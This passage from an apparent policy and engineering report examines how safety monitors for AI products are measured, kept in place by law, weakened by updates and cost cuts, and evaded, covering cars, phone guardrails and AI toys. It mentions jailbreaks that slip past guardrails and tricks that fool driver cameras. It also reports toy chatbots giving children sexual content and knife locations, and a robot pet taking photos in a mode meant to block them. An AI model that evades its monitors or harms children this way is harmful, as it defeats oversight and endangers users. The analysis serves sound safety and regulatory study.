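Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a pedestrian carrying a large box. They sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then change the design to deal with the known hazards and test widely to find unknown ones. The maker must set a criterion for acceptable risk and gather evidence that the car meets it. If the criterion is one harmful event per million hours, the maker needs about 3 million hours of representative driving without such an event to be 95% confident that the car meets it. A major software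 change may mean repeating much of this work.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this thinking to the AI itself. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard. Makers who follow it must write safety requirements for the AI, control the quality of the training and test data, argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep checking after release.

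UL 4600, a safety standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't cover cars that rely on their drivers. Koopman, who testified in the Toyota trial, led the drafting. The standard requires the maker to write a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and to have someone independent assess it. The maker must also track measurements that would reveal a false assumption in the safety case, such as how often the car detects pedestrians later than assumed.

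None of the three documents sets a percentage of AI errors that a monitor must catch. This is reasonable because a percentage means little until people agree on how to measure it, and a maker could choose an easy test. A well-reviewed safety case may also reveal dangers that a single number would hide.

A monitor is easier to weaken when it has no numerical target to meet. If a team switches off error correction, the design fails its single-point fault metric (SPFM) target. The network that checks the AI's view of the road has no such target, so a team that shrinks it has to revise an argument and persuade a reviewer. The outcome depends on the reviewer's skill and authority.

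*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes designing more of the system to be easy to check. Besides labelling an object "pedestrian", the AI that interprets the camera image would report how certain it is, how long the observation remains valid and in which conditions it is reliable. It would report "unknown" when those conditions don't hold. Simpler software could then check the car's plans against explicit rules. This would make many errors visible, but if the AI confidently overlooks a pedestrian, that pedestrian is missing from the description used for these checks. The paper acknowledges that better perception alone can't remove this uncertainty.

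### Why a benchmark score isn't diagnostic coverage

A guardrail's test result may not be equivalent to diagnostic coverage, even though both are percentages of failures caught. The phone version of MobileGrail, the monitor for phone agents, caught 71.4% of harmful actions. That is numerically between the standard's low class of coverage (60%) and its medium class (90%).

But the 71.4% depends on the test set. Researchers chose the 210 harmful sequences, and nobody knows whether real attacks use the same mix of methods. If most thieves use a method the guardrail detects poorly, it will catch far fewer. Even if the mix were right, a sample of 210 would be consistent with a true rate from about 65% to 78%. To be 95% confident that the guardrail catches at least 99% of harmful actions, testers would need to see it catch about 300 in a row.

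Shared blind spots are a bigger problem. Suppose the delivery cart's steering AI and its checking network use the same camera, and 10,000 people step into the cart's path, 200 of them in low sun. The steering AI misses 1% of people in normal light and 50% of people in low sun, or 198 in total. The checking network finds 95% of people in normal light and 40% in low sun.

The checking network scores 94% on all 10,000 people. But it catches only 133 of the steering AI's 198 misses, or 67%, because more than half of those misses happen in low sun, where the checking network is also poor. The 67% is the figure comparable to diagnostic coverage, and a benchmark that tests only the checking network can't measure it. The real figure could be lower still, because the two networks may tend to miss the same individuals.

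The inputs also change after the test. Unlike a memory cell protected by an error-correction circuit, people can learn what a check misses. Tesla owners discovered that a photograph could fool the cabin camera, and people who write jailbreaks look for prompts that guardrails don't recognise. Inputs can also change without hostile intent, as when a cart tested on dry pavements meets snow or people in Halloween costumes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that a model's strong benchmark result doesn't establish that the whole system will behave safely under such changes.

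Hardware coverage has some of these problems too. Engineers estimate it from standard failure models, and a single event can disable both a part and its check. But a chip has a limited number of points that can fail, so engineers can inject a fault at each one and see whether the check reacts, whereas they can't test every possible street scene.

### Assumptions that stop being true

A company that makes safety chips usually doesn't know which car they will go into. ISO 26262 lets it develop the chip on stated assumptions, which the buyer must check. Suppose the processor in the steering computer reaches 99% coverage only if the carmaker's software runs a self-test ten times a second, and 90% without it. If the software team never adds the test, the processor's undetected failures rise from 1 FIT to 10. The total for the whole computer rises from 2 FIT to 11, and its SPFM falls from 99.0%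 to 94.5%. The computer then fails two ASIL D targets, although the data sheet still describes the chip as suitable for ASIL D.

The standard requires the carmaker to confirm every assumption or analyse the consequences if one is false. The rule is sound, but it relies on someone reading a long manual and telling the team whose processor time the test would use. Drivers can also make an assumption false. The NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking in cars with partial automation, though the braking system probably couldn't have prevented the two fatal crashes.

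Updates cause a similar problem. ISO 26262 requires engineers to reassess safety after a change, but that protects only the processor time specified in a safety requirement. Engineers often leave some capacity free as a precaution, and a later team can fill it if no requirement depends on it. Tesla may have done this with Hardware 3's second node.

An update can also undermine an assumption without changing the part that relies on it. Loosening the cabin camera's monitoring doesn't alter the steering software, but the steering system's grade may depend on an attentive driver. Each of Tesla's changes was small, and owners welcomed them. To notice their combined effect, someone would have to compare how drivers behave after two years of looser monitoring with how the original hazard analysis assumed they would behave.

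### What a coverage target for AI monitors would need

Engineers could calculate coverage for an AI monitor in the same way as for hardware if they had a list of failure types, the rate of each, and an independent measure of how many the monitor catches:

coverage = sum of (rate × share caught) ÷ sum of rates

With invented numbers for the delivery cart, the calculation would look like this:

| How the steering AI fails | Failures per million hours | Share caught | Missed per million hours |
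|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a person in low sun | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Misses a person who is partly hidden | 30 | 80% | 6 |
| Misjudges how far away a person is | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 63% | 37 |

A simple average of the three detection rates is 73%, which is too high because the monitor is worst at the most common failure. If the maker starts selling the cart in a sunnier country and failures in low sun double, coverage drops to 58%, even though the cart and its monitor have not changed. A target would therefore have to specify where and how people use the product.

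The list of failure types will never be complete, but makers could at least record how often a failure in use fits none of them. If one in five failures fits none, a claim of 99% coverage isn't credible.

Miss rates are hard to measure because a device doesn't log a person it never detected. The maker could fit lasers to a small share of its carts and compare what the lasers detect with what the AI reports. That would cost far less than putting a laser on every cart.

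Someone who doesn't profit from a high score should measure the detection rate, using tests that the maker hasn't seen and replacing them regularly. The tests should use the steering AI's actual failures and run on the product's own computer while it is busy, and a late detection should count as a miss. Otherwise a maker could test a large monitor on a server and ship a small one.

Driver monitoring would be a good place to start because the list of main failures is short: closed eyes, a lowered gaze, a phone in the line of sight, repeated glances away and a blocked camera. The NTSB tested some of these by having a driver hold a phone upright and look at a series of fixed points while investigators recorded how Ford's system classified each gaze. IIHS and the European car-testing programme Euro NCAP already run stricter tests, and the NTSB has asked for US performance standards for partial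 automation.

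## Laws, approvals and liability that make removal costly

A law can keep a monitor in a product without setting a coverage target like those in ISO 26262. Some laws require a particular device, and others require a result, such as a warning within five seconds. A government can also require approval before sale, accident reports, or compensation for people the product injures. These measures all bear on the argument's fourth premise, that nothing binding makes it costly to leave the monitor out. How well each protects a monitor depends on what the maker can still weaken, who checks, and what the maker loses by removing the monitor.

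### Engine immobilizers in Canada and the United States

The best natural experiment involves the engine immobilizer, a security device rather than a monitor. It stops a car from starting unless it recognises a coded key, so a thief can't just break open the ignition and drive away. The owner never notices it in normal use.

In 2002, the Canadian government tried to persuade carmakers to fit immobilizers voluntarily. According to Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Motor Vehicle Safety Regulations (Theft Protection)* (2025), the attempt failed because some makers were reluctant to accept the proposed requirements. In 2005, the government issued a rule that required immobilizers in nearly all new cars and light trucks from 1 September 2007. The rule treated theft as a road safety problem. The Government of Canada (2007) cited a study that found vehicle thefts by young offenders led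 to an average of 27 deaths and 117 serious injuries a year.

The United States had no such rule, but most carmakers fitted immobilizers there anyway. CarPro reports that they were standard on 62% of other makers' models in 2000 and 96% by 2015. Hyundai and Kia made them standard on only 17% of their 2011 models, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*, and on 26% in 2015. The figure was still only 84% in 2022 (Carrier Management, 2024). Both companies had to fit immobilizers to the cars they sold in Canada, so they knew how to do it. They most likely left them out to save money on cheaper models, though fitting rates alone can't prove this.

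The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2024) shows that, despite the omission, theft claims for the two brands were close to the national average before 2020. Then videos explaining how to steal the cars spread on social media. By December 2023, Hyundai had 10 theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicles a year and Kia had 12, while the average for all makers was below 3. In Wisconsin, one of the first states affected, insurers' losses from Hyundai and Kia thefts rose to more than 30 times their 2019 level.

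An analyst who looked at the claims in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that these cars didn't need immobilizers. An AI monitor could look just as unnecessary until someone discovers how to fool the AI it checks.

There is good evidence that the missing immobilizers contributed to the surge, though they weren't its only cause. Car theft in general spiked during the pandemic, and the videos directed thieves to these brands, according to IIHS's *Hyundais, Kias are easy targets amid boom in vehicle thefts*. The evidence comes from a partial substitute for the immobilizers that the companies offered from February 2023, a software upgrade that stops a locked car from starting without its key. Upgraded cars had 53% fewer theft claims than eligible cars without the upgrade, and 64% fewer thefts of the whole vehicle. The Highway Loss Data Institute adjusted for location, model and the driver's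 age, among other things, though owners who got the upgrade may also have been more careful. Vandalism claims were 61% higher for upgraded cars, probably because thieves broke in before finding that the car wouldn't start.

Restoring a safeguard after the sale is also slow. By the end of 2023, fewer than a third of the eligible cars in the Institute's database had received the upgrade.

The comparison between the two countries is weaker than the comparison between makers. The Government of Canada (2005) estimated that about 80% of new vehicles had immobilizers before the rule took effect, so the rule mattered mainly for the remaining fifth of new vehicles. The Government of Canada (2007) also acknowledged in a speech that the growth in thefts was already slowing. The high share of US cars with immobilizers may also be partly due to foreign law. The EU had required immobilizers since 1998,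 and a carmaker that sells one model in several markets may find it simpler to fit the same parts everywhere.

Some of this applies to monitors. An immobilizer, like a monitor, costs money and does nothing visible until something goes wrong. Most makers fitted it without a national mandate, which suggests that makers don't always drop such devices. A few fitted it only when a mandate required it, after voluntary agreement had failed.

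But an immobilizer uses almost no computing power, rarely causes false alarms, and is easy for an inspector to find. An AI monitor can be installed and still miss most dangerous failures. The case is therefore good evidence that a law can get a device fitted, but not that it can keep a monitor effective.

### Driver monitoring as a condition of approval

A stronger kind of rule makes the AI function unavailable without its monitor. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) does this for cars that steer and control their speed while a driver supervises. UNECE is the UN body whose vehicle rules the EU, Japan and many other countries apply, though the United States does not.

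Under the regulation, the assistance may activate only if the system can monitor whether the driver is disengaged. The driver must also be in the seat with the belt fastened, the system must have detected no dangerous failure, and other safety systems such as automatic emergency braking must be working. A carmaker that removed the driver monitor to free memory for other features would therefore lose the assisted driving that customers pay for.

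The regulation also sets deadlines. If a driver looks away from the road at more than 10 km/h, the latest permitted sequence is:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take over immediately |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop |

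At 30 metres per second, the car travels 540 metres in those 18 seconds. That is a long way, but the Tesla that let a reporter scroll through a phone for 80 seconds would have had to begin to stop in under a quarter of that time, if its camera recognised where the reporter was looking.

Waiting five seconds to warn a distracted driver may still be too long. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the European road safety group ETSC, cites a study of ordinary driving in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The EU's distraction rules for unaided driving allow a driver to look down for only 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, so the first warning could come 1.5 seconds later when the car is steering.

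The general requirements leave carmakers other choices. They fix the warning times and the minimum length of a glance at the road that counts, 200 milliseconds, but not the share of distracted drivers the camera must detect. Carmakers also specify which areas count as relevant to driving, though they can't include the dashboard. They must have a strategy for drivers who keep looking away briefly, which was the problem in the San Antonio crash, but the regulation doesn't prescribe one.

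### Who checks, and what happens after an update

Carmakers submit the system to a government approval authority before selling it. The authority examines the safety documents, and the system must pass tests on a track and on public roads. If a carmaker later modifies the approved type, it must tell the authority, which can require more tests or a new approval. A separate UN regulation requires carmakers to manage software updates and work out whether each one affects an approval.

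Regulation 171 makes it harder to weaken a monitor with an update that nobody outside the company knows about. In a country that applies it, a carmaker would probably have to submit a change like Tesla's undocumented loosening of its camera check to the authority if the change affected the approved design. But the carmaker first judges whether it does, and the authority may treat a small change as a matter of paperwork.

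The authority can withdraw its approval if production cars don't match the approved type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carmaker sells 300,000 cars a year at a profit of $2,000 each, and that weakening the monitor saves $20 per car, or $6 million a year. If the authority found out and sales stopped for a month, the carmaker would lose $50 million, so the cut would pay only if the chance of discovery were below 12%. That penalty would deter a company that expects to be checked. The authority normally inspects once every two years, though it may do so at any time.

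Reporting duties help the authority notice problems between inspections. Carmakers must tell it as soon as practical about crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, if the assistance system was on at the time or in the five seconds before. They must also report every year how far cars drove with the system active and how often it had to stop a car because the driver didn't respond.

The annual figures could make weaker monitoring look like an improvement. If a carmaker loosens its monitor, the car gives fewer warnings, so fewer drivers will probably ignore every warning. To detect the weaker monitoring, the authority would also need to know how often drivers look away, and for how long, before the first warning.

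UNECE keeps changing the rules as carmakers add features. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* records the adoption of amendments that let cars start more manoeuvres themselves and omit requests to hold the wheel in some situations, in exchange for stronger driver monitoring. Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring but worried that the new features came too close to fully automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026). China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier version was safe enough. The official leading the work replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the previous one.

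The EU also requires some driver monitoring in cars that don't steer themselves. Under its General Safety Regulation, all new cars have needed drowsiness warnings since July 2024 and distraction warnings since July 2026. A carmaker that has paid for a camera to meet these rules saves little on parts by leaving out the monitor for assisted driving.

### What may be broken when an aircraft departs

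Approval before sale doesn't settle what happens when a monitor breaks years later. Airlines handle this with a minimum equipment list, which specifies what may be out of order when an aircraft departs. The manufacturer and the aviation regulator first agree on a master list for each type of aircraft. The airline then writes its own version, which can be stricter but not looser, and the regulator approves it.

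Everything needed for safe flight must work unless the list makes an exception. Each exception states how many units must still work, what the crew or mechanics must do to compensate, and how long the airline has to make the repair. In the United States, the standard limits are 3, 10 or 120 days, depending on the item.

A similar list for the delivery cart might let it run for three days at half speed with a broken side camera, but forbid it to leave the depot if its collision monitor had failed. Most consumer products have the opposite default and keep running unless their designers thought of a reason to stop them. An airline's list also prevents a faulty reading light from grounding a whole fleet, so the airline has less reason to resent the rule or look for ways round it.

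The list helps only if someone knows that an item is broken, and airlines didn't know that most 737 MAX aircraft lacked a working sensor alert. The list also covers items mostly one at a time, although faults can be connected. In August 2008, a Spanair jet crashed on take-off from Madrid, killing 154 people. Mechanics had found a temperature probe overheating on the ground and disconnected its heater, which the list allowed if the aircraft avoided icy conditions. The crew then tried to take off without extending the flaps, and the alarm meant to warn them did not sound. The heater and the alarm shared a relay, so the overheating may have been a symptom of the fault that disabled the alarm, though investigators could not establish this for certain.

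### European rules for AI products

The EU's AI Act contains duties for "high-risk" AI that could protect monitors in many other products from removal, but most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

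AI in such a product counts as high-risk if it is the product or a safety component, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The maker must then manage risks throughout the product's life, keep logs, and make the AI accurate and robust. It must also design the AI so that people can oversee it and, where appropriate, stop it in a safe state. After the sale, the maker must monitor how the AI performs and report serious incidents.

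These duties make oversight harder to ignore, but they don't necessarily require an automatic monitor. A maker might satisfy the human oversight duty with a stop button and good instructions. That may be enough for a slow machine with an operator beside it, but not for a cart that has to brake within 250 milliseconds.

The 2026 changes also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience or better performance, with no bearing on safety, doesn't count. A component counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A steering AI should count because its failure would endanger people, whatever its maker calls it. An AI monitor meant to prevent injuries also counts, so adding one could bring extra duties that a simple non-AI check would avoid.

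The transition rules give makers another reason to leave designs alone. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This spares makers from redesigning products that work well, but it might also discourage a company from adding a monitor in 2029, because the change could require it to bring the whole AI system up to the new standard.

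Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has barred companies from offering AI that can foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The possible safeguards it lists include guardrails that run while the AI is in use, cleaner training data, and training the model to refuse. A phone maker short of memory could therefore choose better training over a guardrail model, but it would have to show that the result was adequate. The rule has no exemption for older models.

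Cars fall largely outside the AI Act's direct duties because they have their own approval rules. The 2026 changes treat machinery similarly, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the Machinery Regulation as the main framework for AI with a safety function in machines. That regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the European Commission must add requirements equivalent to the AI Act's by 2 August 2028.

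The Machinery Regulation is the most relevant law for a product like the delivery cart. It requires a self-driving machine either to work in an enclosed, protected area or to carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. A maker selling the cart for use on European pavements couldn't leave out obstacle detection just to save money.

The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. It is unclear whether this covers a network that stops learning before the sale. If it does, replacing the cart's laser with a second neural network would save money on parts but require an outside assessment. That would favour keeping the laser, which is the simpler monitor and, in this case, the better one.

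### US and Chinese rules

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, tests some of them and investigates defects afterwards. Federal law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling equipment that a safety standard requires. But no federal standard requires driver monitoring for partial automation, so the ban doesn't apply to it.

NHTSA can still treat a weak driver monitor as a defect. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers using Autopilot, after NHTSA concluded that the existing checks might not prevent misuse. Within two years, Tesla was loosening its camera monitoring. A recall can force a maker to improve a monitor once, but without a standard, no fixed minimum stops the maker from weakening it later.

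In 2021, NHTSA also ordered companies to report crashes involving driver assistance. The order covers systems in use within 30 seconds of the crash, so it should catch more cases than the UN's five-second window. But having to report crashes doesn't by itself oblige a company to keep a monitor.

China controls updates more tightly. Since February 2025, its regulators have required carmakers to file software updates with the government before sending them to cars. Officials could notice a weakened monitor if they examine the filing. In January 2026, China was still developing a national standard for assisted driving that corresponds to Regulation 171.

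### Liability after harm

Under liability law, the maker can choose any monitor or none, but must pay damages if that choice injures someone. Liability works by making the maker bear a larger share of the harm.

Liability and public pressure can lead companies to adopt a safeguard without a mandate, as they did with Hyundai and Kia. Both companies said their cars met US standards, as Shepardson (2022) reports. But in 2023 they agreed to pay about $200 million to settle owners' claims covering roughly 9 million cars, and in December 2025 they promised a group of US states that all their future cars for the US market would have immobilizers. Canada had required immobilizers 18 years earlier, and the companies made their promise only after a wave of thefts. The settlement came to about $22 per car, which might be less than the companies had saved by leaving immobilizers out.

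The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make liability stricter for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It covers software, including AI. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless.

Several of its provisions affect monitors. The maker remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale from things it controls, such as software updates, so it can't defend an update that weakened a monitor by arguing that the product was safe when sold. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and presume the product was defective if the maker refuses. This would help in a case like Toyota's, where outsiders couldn't judge the throttle software without the source code. A court can also presume a defect if the case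 is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The directive also strengthens safety mandates. If a product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes the product was defective. For example, if a cart without the required obstacle detection hit someone, the victim wouldn't need an expert to argue that a better design was possible. The missing device would establish the presumption, though the maker could try to rebut it.

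A company with $2 million in assets can't pay for $10 million of harm. The directive partly addresses this by letting people harmed by products from outside the EU claim against the importer and, in some cases, the company that stores and ships the products. An importer with more assets may ask for proof that the monitor works. But if the importer is also small, liability may still cost the two firms less than the harm they cause.

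The different approaches protect different things:

| Approach | What it fixes | What the maker can still weaken | Who checks | What removal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required device, as with Canada's immobilizers | The device is present and passes a set standard | Protection against newer threats | The maker, with government tests and audits | A recall and penalties |
| Performance requirement, as with the EU's distraction warnings | When the device must respond | Performance in situations outside the tests | An approval authority | Loss of approval |
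| Approval with control of changes, as in Regulation 171 | The AI function works only with its monitor | Accuracy, within the approved design | An approval authority, before sale and after changes | The AI function itself, and possibly all sales |
| Minimum equipment list | What must work before each departure | Nothing on the list, but hidden faults escape it | The airline and its regulator | The aircraft stays on the ground |
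| Duty to report incidents | What the regulator learns | The monitor itself | The regulator, using the maker's data | Nothing directly, but perhaps an investigation |
| Liability | Who pays for the harm | Anything, if claims cost less than the monitor | A court, after an injury | Damages and legal costs |

The approval model protects monitors best when computing power is short, because a maker that removes the monitor cannot use the freed capacity for the same AI function. Reporting and liability offer weaker protection on their own, but they can reveal failures that the approval tests missed.

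### The case against fixed mandates

Complying with a mandate costs the same for a fairly safe product as for a dangerous one. The $20 monitor in the earlier example prevented $90 of harm per cart, but it would prevent only $9 on a slower, lighter cart with a tenth of the risk. Requiring it on half a million of those carts would cost $10 million to prevent $4.5 million of harm. Regulators can avoid this mismatch by grading products by risk, as ISO 26262 does, but makers then have a reason to argue for a lower grade.

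Mandates also go out of date. Canada's immobilizer rule still referred to a 1998 standard when the government proposed an update in December 2025. By then, thieves had moved on from screwdrivers and wire cutters to devices that copy a key's signal or program a new key through the car's diagnostic port. The rule named a specific edition of the standard, so later editions had no legal force until the government amended the rule. The proposal would give carmakers another two years to comply.

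Canada Gazette estimates that the update would cost 0.8 million Canadian dollars over ten years, shared among about 45 companies and almost all for paperwork, so a high price didn't cause the delay. But the low cost suggests that the update may change little. It would broaden the list of attack tools that makers consider without requiring tests against every tool, and industry groups commented that recent versions of the standards were mostly administrative. IGARR's *Planned revision of the CMVSS theft protection standard* (2024) adds that profit-driven theft by organised crime lies outside the minister's powers under the vehicle safety law.

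An old mandate can still be useful. The theft method that spread on social media relied on cars not having an immobilizer, so even the 1998 standard protected against it. The greater danger is that a company treats the old requirement as the most it needs to do. AI monitors would probably go out of date faster than immobilizers, since a test that is difficult today may be easy for next year's models, and people keep finding new ways to fool monitors.

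Makers may also fit a monitor just to pass the test. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and cut pollution more during the test than on the road. European authorities had approved many of those cars before they went on sale. A driver monitor could similarly be good at detecting the few gaze directions in an official test but bad at detecting that a driver is looking at a phone held in front of the road. Unannounced tests on cars bought from ordinary dealers would make this harder, as would changing the test each year.

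A mandate that annoys people may be repealed. For the 1974 model year, US regulators led carmakers to fit a system that stopped a car from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Even a bag of shopping or a dog on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. Drivers disliked the system so much that Congress had banned regulators from requiring it by the end of 1974, although it would probably have saved lives. Regulation 171 is less strict, because a driver who refuses to be monitored loses only the automated assistance and can still start and drive the car.

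## Phones, toys, home robots and drones

Monitors in cheap AI products are often weak, and some are missing. For toys and drones, where the evidence is best, a shortage of computing power explains very little of this. If such a shortage removes oversight anywhere, it should do so in cheap products, because few of them need an approval like the one Regulation 171 requires for assisted driving. For example, a company can design a talking bear, have a factory build it and list it on Amazon without showing any authority how it checks the bear's answers.

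### Phones

Apple and Google both build a small language model into their phones' software that apps can use to summarise or rewrite text. Zhang and Couque (2024), in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, explain that Google's model, Gemini Nano, processes prompts on the phone without server calls. A filter for it therefore has to share the phone's memory and battery with the model.

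Apple and Google both include safety filters in their on-device AI despite the limited computing power. Apple's filter checks both the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out (Kery and Chu, 2025, *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*). Apps reach Google's Gemini Nano model through a system service called AICore, which has safety filters built in (Google, *Gemini Nano*, developer page). One copy of these filters serves every app, so no developer can save memory by leaving them out.

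Google seems to have withheld the whole feature from weak phones. heise online's *Gemini Nano* reported in 2025 that Google apparently excluded phones with less computing power when it opened the model to other companies' apps. Those phones got neither the model nor the filter, whereas the scarcity argument predicts that they would get the model without the filter.

Developers push back against these filters because of false alarms, not a lack of computing power. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer complained that the filter rejected any news article about someone dying. The developer called Apple's system "essentially useless" for a product unless Apple fixed it. As an invented example, if an app summarises 50 articles a day and the filter wrongly blocks 2% of them, the user sees one failed summary a day on average.

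Apple offers a more permissive filter setting for apps that transform text. *Safety and Best Practices*, a guide for developers, explains that the setting works only when the app asks for plain text. An app that asks for structured data, such as a card with separate fields for a name and a birthplace, still gets the default filter. *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* reports that the default filter blocked a structured-data request, "Tell me about Judd Trump", who is a snooker player. The guide recommends requesting the data as plain text and converting it afterwards. Developers can therefore weaken Apple's filter, and are teaching each other how, but this setting doesn't remove it.

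App makers can avoid Apple's and Google's built-in filters by putting a different model in the app. That model is then checked only if the maker chooses to add a guardrail. A model with 1 billion parameters takes up about 500 megabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and a guardrail model of the same size would double that. The larger download would lose the app's maker some customers, and few customers would ever notice the guardrail. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* makes developers "solely responsible" for the safety of their apps, even when they use Google's own model.

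There is no public evidence that Apple or Google has shrunk a filter to save memory. This is only weak evidence that they haven't, because outsiders would struggle to notice a smaller filter in a system update. The documentation shows that the filters exist, but developers can't work out from it what share of harmful text they catch. For agents that operate other apps, the best-measured guardrail is still MobileGrail, a research system.

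### Toys

An AI toy usually contains a microphone, a speaker and a small computer that sends the child's words to a chatbot on a server. Three groups of tests since late 2025 show that the checks on these chatbots often fail.

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. They found that toy makers had fitted guardrails, but that these varied in quality and sometimes broke down entirely. The worst was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy. Combs (2025) reports that it explained how to light a match and discussed sexual topics in conversations lasting more than ten minutes.

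Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026) covered three more toys, including one that PIRG had also tested. All three had guardrails, but 27% of their answers were unsuitable for children.

PIRG then tested seven toys for its 2026 report, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two of them, a $120 panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to look for dangerous objects. The panda listed ten places to find knives. Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after its bunny failed the year before.

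The testers were adults trying to make the toys fail, so the results don't show how often a child hears such things. A three-year-old is unlikely to steer a conversation with a toy bear towards sex, but might well ask it where the knives are.

The failing checks almost certainly ran on servers, or consisted only of instructions and training given to the chatbot. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on. A chatbot told at the start to behave like a children's toy can drift from that instruction in this way, whereas a separate monitor that checked each answer on its own would stay equally strict throughout. Some of these toys may therefore have had no separate monitor, only a model that usually behaved well. The tests can't settle this, because a monitor that reads the whole conversation could also become less reliable as it gets longer.

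The computing needed to check messages on a server costs very little. The small text classifier that Cruz Filho and colleagues built takes about 24 milliseconds per check. If a child and a toy exchange 100 messages each way every day, checking all of them takes about half an hour of processor time a year. At 5 cents an hour (an invented price), that comes to between two and three cents a year, while Alilo charges $4.99 a month for its chatbot.

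A toy maker may be short of money for engineering rather than computing power. An off-the-shelf classifier looks for content that is harmful to anyone, so it may not flag instructions for lighting a match, which are fine for an adult. Someone has to build and test a filter for small children. If that costs $200,000 (also an invented figure), it adds 20 cents to each toy for a company that sells a million, but $20 for a company that sells ten thousand. A faster chip or a smaller monitor would not fix this shortage.

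In PIRG's latest tests, the Ropet robotic pet photographed a researcher with its Minor Mode switched on, although the maker says that mode stops the toy from taking new photos. Software can enforce that rule with hardly any computing, by checking one setting before it uses the camera.

Kumma's recovery shows that a critical report and a suspension by an AI supplier can make a toy company act. Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025) recounts that OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG's first report, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear for a time. By mid-December 2025 the bear was back on sale and no longer explained how to light matches. A year later, it cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats. FoloToy had improved its check within weeks, which a company can do when the check runs on a server.

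The model's supplier enforced its contract here, but only after bad publicity. A later PIRG study, reported by Futurism, found that AI companies do little to police the developers who use their models. Shops can also act. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026), on the trade blog toynews-online.biz, reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled two of the tested toys. But campaigners found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site in November 2026, priced from $29 to $499. Amazon replied that it requires its sellers to follow the law.

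The law requires little of them. US rules limit lead in children's toys to 100 parts per million, and officials seize shipments that exceed it, but no comparable limit exists for what a toy may tell a child. The EU's new toy regulation requires companies to consider children's mental health, but it doesn't apply until August 2030. In March 2026, two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate how companies market AI toys (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026).

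California chose to ban toys with companion chatbots instead of requiring a monitor. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) describes a law against making or selling them until 1 January 2031. Better monitoring won't make these toys legal to sell in California before then. The California State Senate presents the pause as time to write proper standards. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions, so some makers may try to avoid the ban by removing the toy's memory of earlier chats.

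Computing power could become a constraint if makers move the chatbot into the toy, which would save on server bills and keep recordings of children's voices at home. The guardrail would then need memory in a toy that may sell for $29. At 2026 prices, the smaller version of MobileGrail would use about $22 worth of memory.

### Home robots

Makers have little reason to remove the monitors from the oldest types of home robot. Robot vacuum cleaners have downward-facing sensors that stop them at the top of the stairs. These sensors need almost no computing power, and they save the maker from replacing broken robots. The international safety standard for robot lawnmowers requires the blades to stop when someone lifts the machine.

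A robot with arms needs a limit on how hard it can hit someone. The usual starting point is ISO/TS 15066, a specification for factory robots that work beside people. It models a collision as a mass striking a spring and gives a maximum safe speed:

v = F ÷ √(μ × k)

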